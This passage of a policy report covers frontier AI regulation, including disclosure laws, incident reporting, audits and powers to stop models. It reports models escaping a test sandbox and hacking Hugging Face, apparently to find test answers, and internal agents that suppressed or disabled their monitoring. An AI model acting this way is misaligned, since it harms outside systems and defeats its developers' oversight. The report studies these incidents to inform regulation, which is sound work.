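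The rules could also provoke the United States. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission can reduce that risk, but not remove it, by applying the same criteria to European and foreign developers. If the Commission avoided every case involving a large American company, the top tier would have little practical effect.

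Safety advocates mostly complain that enforcement is too slow. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, wrote that information requests alone will not enforce the Act. His *EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement falls short of what he would like. The Commission can fairly reply that it had held its powers for only two months by then, and that a badly prepared case could fail in court. That reply will be less convincing if the AI Office still has about 40 safety staff when a hundred or more models exceed the threshold.

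Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wants the Commission to avoid concentrating on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. Because the AI Office has so few staff, it has good reason to first investigate the dangers that could kill the most people. But other officials could handle many complaints about rights without taking safety specialists away from their work.

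Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a developer can answer a market restriction by saying it has shut the model down and is using another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Such limits would be more effective if they covered all of the developer's tests, since the next model may run in the same faulty testing environment.

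## Disclosure and incident reporting

US state laws on frontier AI mainly require developers to provide information, and developers don't need permission to release a model. Only California's SB 53 is in force so far. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds outside audits, will follow.

### The duties in SB 53

SB 53 places some duties on every frontier developer and more on large ones. This table draws on Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

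| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| New models | Publish a report by the time of release, covering intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk in that report |
| Internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
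| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; if death or serious injury is imminent, tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Staff who raise concerns | No retaliation | Provide an anonymous reporting channel |

The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. The company decides what to promise on each subject. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification".

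Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can still demand it.

Incident reports are exempt from public records laws. As Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains, the state will publish only anonymous yearly summaries.

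The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage AI risk when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the act. Large developers must give monthly updates to anyone who uses their anonymous reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. According to the law firm Steptoe, the burden of proof shifts to the company after the employee makes an initial showing. An engineer on another team who notices a danger doesn't get these protections and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

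Only the attorney general can enforce the other duties. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 minutes, so the fine matters less to it than the publicity, unless a court finds many separate violations.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In March 2026, legislators removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and replaced most of the text with wording from California's law.

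| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

Under the New York Legislature's text, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion. Three days is too short for a full investigation, but the developer can amend its report later.

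New York also went beyond California in some ways. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can add reporting duties by regulation, such as reporting what a company learned after an incident. However, the act has no section on whistleblowers, although Sexton says in a summary of the two states' laws that both protect them.

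The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A small company that trained a frontier model must report an incident within 72 hours, but the clause sets no fine if the company doesn't.

### Turning a promise into a duty

An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Under this approach, a company states publicly what it will do, and employees, researchers and competitors can compare its conduct with its promises. If they find a gap, the attorney general can sue. Anthropic endorsed the law partly because companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition increased.

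Mandatory disclosure suits a field in which legislators don't yet know which tests or safeguards work best. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) contains little that requires developers to take greater precautions against greater risks. It states that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this is a statement of intent. In practice, each company's framework determines what it has to do.

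### What developers published

By September 2026, twelve developers had published safety frameworks, many before any law required it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version and tested whether companies were open about their changes.

The study traced 710 commitments from seven companies across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the strength of a promise or the consequence of a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

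Eight revisions came with an account of what had changed, but readers of those accounts would not have learned of 252 of the 392 material changes (64%). For 134 of the 252, the account at least mentioned the general kind of commitment involved. The company gave no indication of the other 118, which were 30% of all the material changes in those revisions.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates research, while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

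Openness did not improve after SB 53 took effect. The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and some companies may not be subject to it. Zhu had no second human coder and relied on Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, for much of the coding and checking. On a sample, two other Claude models gave similar overall results but often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change.

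The study, which is not a legal audit, found that xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, from December 2025 to June 2026, contained 44 material changes. If xAI is a large developer under SB 53 and these changes amount to a material modification, it should have published a justification within 30 days.

A company can satisfy the current rule by explaining its general reasons for a change. Zhu proposes that the company also list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information and take almost no effort to produce. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, the move to version 3.0.

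Anthropic also keeps two documents: the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, and the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably not enforceable as part of the legal framework, though a misleading statement about it might still break the law. By July 2026 the compliance framework had been through four versions, and Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its website, so outsiders can read the list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

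### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model OpenAI had placed at its High level for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required models at that level to have safeguards against their own misbehaviour, and that the group saw no sign OpenAI had added them.

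OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

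An AI company's published safety framework is hard to enforce if the company can explain afterwards what it meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and legislators could apply the same rule to safety frameworks. Companies might respond by promising less, so the rule would work best alongside minimum requirements for what a framework must contain.

### The hack that OpenAI did not have to report

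The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was a much more serious test of the law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking systems. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

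Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced its models' role five days later. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the intrusion didn't meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
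- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. That exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

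A later discovery at OpenAI fits the fourth kind better. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An agent that switches off its monitor may well be deceiving its developer. Whether OpenAI had to file a report would depend on how much the behaviour increased the risk of catastrophe.

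Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether companies have filed them on time. Deadlines also run from discovery, which can come late. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. A company with poor monitoring could meet even a short deadline and still tell the authorities long after the danger began.

### California's case against OpenAI

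Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said his team was looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Separately, fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI.

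On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Bonta wants a court to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged conduct.

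OpenAI responded that every major AI company faces the same problem and that the suit singles out OpenAI. The company says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

The case supports the idea that officials can enforce public promises, but it also suggests that they could sometimes do so without SB 53, because a general ban on deceptive business practices already covers false claims about safety. SB 53 adds the most when a company would otherwise have made no promises.

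The lawsuit also shows what the reporting rules missed. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

### Weak frameworks

A company can write a weak framework and comply with it fully. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarised SB 53's requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

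The law gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises 200 hours of outside testing for every model breaks the law if it does only 150, while a company that promises to consider outside testing where appropriate can do none and still comply. This incentive may be one cause of the weakening that Zhu found, although companies were already weakening their commitments before 2026.

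Publication limits this somewhat, because customers and journalists can see that the second framework is vague. In its case for comparing companies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that outside assessments can also help regulators find gaps. But the companies that most need pressure care least about their reputations. A few minimum requirements, such as testing whether every frontier model can help with biological weapons, would still leave companies free to choose their methods.

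Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague agreement.

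### The burden on companies

Others worry that the law already produces too much paperwork. The Reason Foundation points out that large developers must file summaries of internal risk every quarter even when nothing has changed, and fears that the filings will become a formality unless the state analyses them. The state could let a company confirm in one sentence that its last assessment still holds, which would save work for both.

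In 2025 OpenAI warned Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. A year later, after the hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, as well as better cybersecurity. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says such rules could protect established companies from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

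The complaint about small firms is weak against the present law, which only requires a small frontier developer to write a short report for each release and disclose rare, very serious incidents. It is stronger against OpenAI's proposal, since OpenAI says its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and computing, and delayed its research. Legislators could reduce the burden by limiting the monitoring duty to models with advanced cyber abilities.

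### Evidence for stricter rules

Supporters of disclosure answer both complaints by arguing that it gives regulators the evidence they need before they write stricter rules. Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describe providing this evidence as a purpose of SB 53.

So far, much of the most useful evidence has come from outside mandatory reporting. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack although SB 53 did not require it to, and the figure of 80 losses of control emerged during the attorney general's investigation. When KQED reported in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes. The others may have had none or may have chosen not to disclose them.

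Better incident rules would fix much of this. They could require a developer to report whenever a model enters an outsider's system without permission or disables its monitoring, even during tests and even if no one is hurt. Eighty short reports from one company would not overwhelm a state agency, and they would show whether the problem was getting worse. Ziosi also calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, still called it strong in July. In September, Pho reports, he said that Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law.

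The state also needs people who can understand the reports. Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain.

The stricter rules may never follow. CSIS found that state bills modelled on existing industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. Legislators could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger further duties. For example, a second escape that reaches an outside company within a year could trigger compulsory containment standards for every developer testing models of similar ability.

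## Audits and independent verifiers

A disclosure law leaves outsiders to take much of what a developer publishes on trust. An audit sends someone from outside the company to check. People use the word for three different jobs, and a company can pass one while failing another:

- A **compliance audit** checks whether the company does what its safety framework promises.
- An **adequacy review** judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.
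- A **model test** examines what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to giving every new model a written quiz on microbiology and adding filters if the model scores above 80%. The latest model scores 75%, so the company releases it without filters. Three verifiers could then do their jobs properly and reach different findings. A compliance auditor finds the records in order and passes the company. An adequacy reviewer objects that a quiz is a poor measure of how much practical help the model can give in a laboratory. A tester gives the model to novices and finds that it coaches them through the steps where beginners usually get stuck.

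Tests of a model can miss some of its abilities, and they don't show whether the company protects the model's weights or listens to its safety staff.

This is what each US law or bill requires from outsiders:

| Law, bill or agreement | Compliance audit | Adequacy review | Model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's final RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Every year | No | No |
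| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developers | Every year | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), very large developers | Every year | At least every six months | Depends on the verifier's approved methods |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Checks whether internal controls work | No | No |

SB 53, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how much outsiders were involved with each new model. Readers can therefore learn that no independent party tested a model, but the company does not have to arrange a test. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by normally requiring its signatories to get an outside evaluation of a model in the top tier.

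### The audit duty in Illinois

SB 315 is the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Senate voted for it 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

Illinois requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. It identifies these developers by the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. The duty to have a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. The first auditors will therefore have little history under Illinois law to examine, although many companies will have had frameworks under California's law for two years.

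The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to check compliance with all of Section 10 of the act. Besides the framework, that section covers the reports that accompany new models, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports is in a different section, so an auditor would check whether the company follows its own procedure for identifying incidents, but need not check whether it reported each one to the state on time.

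The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. The audit clause doesn't require the auditor to have a licence, and it doesn't specify whether a consulting contract between the auditor and the company counts as a financial interest.

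Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may make them read on its premises and restrict note-taking. The FRONTIER Act has a very similar clause, but it also gives auditors access to staff and computer systems, which the Illinois clause does not. This difference could matter a good deal, because an engineer may know that people routinely skip a procedure that looks perfect in the documents.

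The auditor's report must:

- state whether the company has substantially complied
- describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements
- assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to make the framework work
- set out the methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. It also lets officials request the report only "with redactions", so the audited company decides, at least at first, what the state can read. Giving the attorney general the full text would be an easy improvement, since the act already exempts unredacted reports from public records requests.

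A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but it could give the attorney general evidence for a case. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

As in the quiz example, the audit's main limitation is that the company sets the standards it is checked against. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", so a company that promises less gives the auditor less to check. Audits still add something to California's approach. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required. An auditor with access to internal records could have examined the question before a watchdog group raised it.

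Illinois may never use its audit if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which would displace state audit duties, before 2028.

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act adds an adequacy review for the companies in its highest tier. Federally licensed private organisations would carry out the review. The July text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, calls them independent verification organizations.

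To get a licence, an applicant gives the Commerce Department a plan covering its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will prescribe corrections and how it will keep up with new technology. The department may license the applicant only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on the decision.

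The company then hires a licensed verifier and must give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Each report sets off a fixed sequence:

1. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't soften it first.
2. Within 14 days the company tells the verifier what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
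4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government its response and the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Developers release new models every few months, so the verifier can report more often than every six months, and it must send a further report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

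The verifier can't stop a release itself. The July text doesn't require the company to adopt every recommendation, although the department's regulations could require some corrections.

The verifier's task is also difficult because the bill's standard requires weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. A team that is excellent at breaking filters may not know how to value a model's benefits to medicine or software. The regulations could solve this by giving verifiers minimum safeguards to check and leaving officials to weigh the benefits.

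A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company failed to adopt. This discourages careless approval. It may also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, so that they can later show they had identified the one that mattered. Officials would then have to pick out the serious warnings from a long list.

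The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, few organisations would accept the work, because one mistake could bring billions of dollars in claims. But the immunity also covers gross carelessness, so the threat of losing their licence is almost the only incentive for verifiers to be careful. It would be better to give immunity only to verifiers that followed their approved plan.

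Virginia is considering a similar system. DLA Piper reports that a recent state law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether independent verification would be feasible and what effects it would have.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released in December 2026, would place government evaluators inside companies instead. The US nuclear regulator already does something similar by stationing resident inspectors at power plants.

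An evaluator on a government salary doesn't need the company to renew a contract. Someone who works in the building every day can also notice things a visiting auditor would miss, such as a team that starts using an unreleased model before the safety staff have finished reviewing it. An agency with staff at every large developer can compare their practices and warn one company about a failure at another.

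Government inspection also has considerable disadvantages. Government pay makes it hard to recruit people whom AI companies want, and inspectors who spend years with one company may come to see things its way. A single agency is also likely to use similar methods everywhere, whereas competing verifiers might find different problems.

Public employment does not guarantee independence either. The Commerce Department already has a testing centre for advanced AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. An administration could pressure such staff to help a favoured company or punish a critic. Since private verifiers depend on their clients and government evaluators depend on politicians, a law could use each to check the other by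 having government staff repeat a sample of the verifiers' work.

### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can ask the same question and deserve very different amounts of trust. One may have read a company's summary of its tests, while the other ran the tests and interviewed the engineers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

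| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The peak of current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
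| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Covers the company's relevant systems, processes and risks with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to expose a company that is trying to deceive | Rules out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor and read logs that the company selected. At AAL-2, the auditor might choose the logs, interview the engineers and ask who can switch the monitor off. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out a hidden group of computers running agents that appear in no log, which is much harder because the company controls the buildings, the machines and most of the records.

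Since AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, many existing assessments presumably fall below it. A single assessment can also mix features of different levels. In its autumn 2026 study of Anthropic, METR used internal data and interviewed staff, which is closer to AAL-2, but it examined only the speed of AI research and relied on figures the company supplied.

The levels measure how confident an auditor can be, which is separate from how safe the company is. An auditor could complete a thorough AAL-2 audit and conclude that a developer's security is terrible.

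Assurance levels give legislators another way to scale scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act holds the largest companies to a harder test, whether their safeguards are adequate, but it doesn't specify how certain the answer must be. A law could require AAL-1 of every large developer and AAL-2 of those whose models have reached a dangerous capability threshold. Requiring AAL-3 by a fixed date would be a mistake, because nobody yet knows how to provide it.

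Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They suggest periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of things that change daily. A yearly audit under SB 315 would suit the slow-moving matters best. If a company replaced its filters the week after the audit, the published report could describe filters the company no longer used.

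Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models or could sell related services, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their employers might gain from compulsory audits, which is a reason to check the case for audits carefully. However, these authors are also the people most likely to know the limits of present methods, which the paper openly describes.

### Who chooses and pays

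Under SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Both ban fees that depend on the result of a compliance audit, but an auditor paid a flat fee still has a reason to please a client who can hire someone else next year.

Financial auditors have long had a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that badly misrepresented its finances. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required a committee of the company's board to choose the auditor, and created a body to inspect auditors, though companies still pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, an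 "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.

Credit rating agencies show that official recognition isn't enough to make a verifier reliable. US regulators had formally recognised the leading agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, but the companies that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasts of house prices were also to blame, but the agencies had little commercial reason to question those forecasts.

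The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

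An auditor can recheck a chimney more easily than a judgement about whether a model could help make a weapon, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But the same arrangement would be simple to adopt. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee and lets officials order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. Congress could add a levy to pay the verifiers and let the department assign them. Companies could object to a verifier because of a conflict of interest or poor security, but not because it is known to be strict.

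### The supply of auditors

Nobody can count qualified auditors precisely, because the field has no agreed qualification. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme and say that expanding the field quickly without losing quality is among the most urgent challenges.

As a rough estimate, if six companies each needed two reports a year, and each report occupied 15 specialists for three months, the work would take 540 person-months a year, or 45 people working full-time. That is a small number for an accounting firm but a large one for a field whose members need to understand model testing, computer security and sometimes biology, and whom AI companies may also want to hire.

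Stricter independence rules would shrink the supply of verifiers further. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. This would prevent an engineer from approving safeguards she recently designed, but it would also exclude some of the people who know the systems best. One compromise would bar former staff only from auditing their former employer. Verifiers could also form consortia or subcontract, which the FRONTIER Act allows if the main verifier remains responsible for the result.

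To allow for a shortage of verifiers, the bill would not require a very large developer to hire one until a year after the department licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. If the department took the full 180 days it has to write the licensing rules, the requirement would begin at least 18 months after the bill became law. If no applicant qualified, the requirement would never begin. The bill also orders a yearly report to Congress on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Congress could shorten the wait by letting government evaluators do the reviews until there are enough verifiers.

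### The deadline of 31 December 2026

The six companies that signed the September accord with the White House have promised to hire auditors much sooner. They accepted the deadline at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. Each also promised to set up its own safety monitoring team by that deadline.

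The deadline rests on the accord, not on a statute. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that missed the deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine. If it falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, it might face a claim for deceiving the public, as OpenAI does in California over its safeguards.

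Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's internal controls work. The December statement describes controls that monitor models' alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This description fits the escapes of summer 2026 well, but it does not expressly cover help with biological weapons. The auditors' role under the accord also does not include judging whether a company should release a model.

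The order of the dates is also awkward. Stan reports that the companies need only announce a plan for their technical controls by 31 December and have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards in place, so an auditor may have no finished standard to audit against in its first month. If the companies ask their auditors to help write the standards, the auditors will later be checking their own work. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

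The companies accepted the dates, and some were already taking several of the accord's steps or had promised to. At the signing in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more guarded than the president. He said the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacks. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord tried to balance regulation with room for innovation.

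The accord states that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. If the companies published their auditors' names, access and pay, legislators could learn from real contracts before the Illinois duty begins in 2028.

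## The power to delay or stop a model

An auditor can find that a model is dangerous, but only an official or a judge can keep it off the market. The European Commission can already restrict or recall a model in the EU. Congress has not given any American official an equivalent power designed for AI, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two new models from all its users.

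### Licences, review periods, emergency orders and injunctions

Governments have four main tools for stopping a model, and they differ in who has to prove what. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, and inconclusive tests suggest that it may be able to break into hospital networks without human help.

If the law requires a licence, the developer must prove that the model is safe enough and may not release it until an official approves it. American drug companies work under such a system. They must give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug is safe and "substantial evidence" that it works, and a standard review takes about ten months to a year. The inconclusive test would keep the model off the market until the developer had run a better one. The developer could challenge a refusal in court, but judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, and the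 model would stay unreleased during the case.

Under a review period, the developer submits the model and waits for a fixed time, such as 30 days. If officials do nothing, the developer can release the model when that time ends and doesn't have to appeal a refusal. Large mergers in the United States work roughly this way. The companies notify the government and wait, and officials who want to block the merger have to persuade a court.

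An emergency order lets an official halt a model within hours or days, even after release. The official has to show that a serious danger is close, often with only preliminary evidence, and the developer usually argues its case afterwards. Officials might disagree about whether to stop the hospital model because it "may" be dangerous or wait for a clearer test.

A judge issues an injunction, and whoever asks for it has the burden of proof. For a preliminary injunction, US federal courts generally require the applicant to show that it will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. A judge can issue a temporary order almost at once, normally for no more than 14 days, and either side can appeal against a later injunction. An inconclusive test of a model would probably not be enough to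 get an injunction, because it does not show that harm is likely.

Who has to go to court also matters. If an official can block a model and the company has to sue, the model stays off the market while the judge considers the case, whereas people can use it in the meantime if the official has to sue first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators favoured a power to block, which companies could challenge in federal court. In September they had not settled how much power the government should hold.

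### Four proposals compared

| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Who decides, and on what showing | Timing | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department; the developer needs its approval | Before release | The approval rule concerns release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Models must meet federal safety standards; officials can block release or order an emergency halt | Commerce Secretary; a model that seems unacceptably dangerous or, in an emergency, a "serious and immediate danger" | Emergency power almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Government tests before internal deployment; possible limits on the pace of development |
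| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | Commerce Secretary; "imminent catastrophic risk" | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Orders can cover development and internal use |
| Draft circulated by Anthropic | Court order blocking release or use | A federal court, after the Commerce Department proves a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | First suspension of 45 days | Orders can cover use as well as release |

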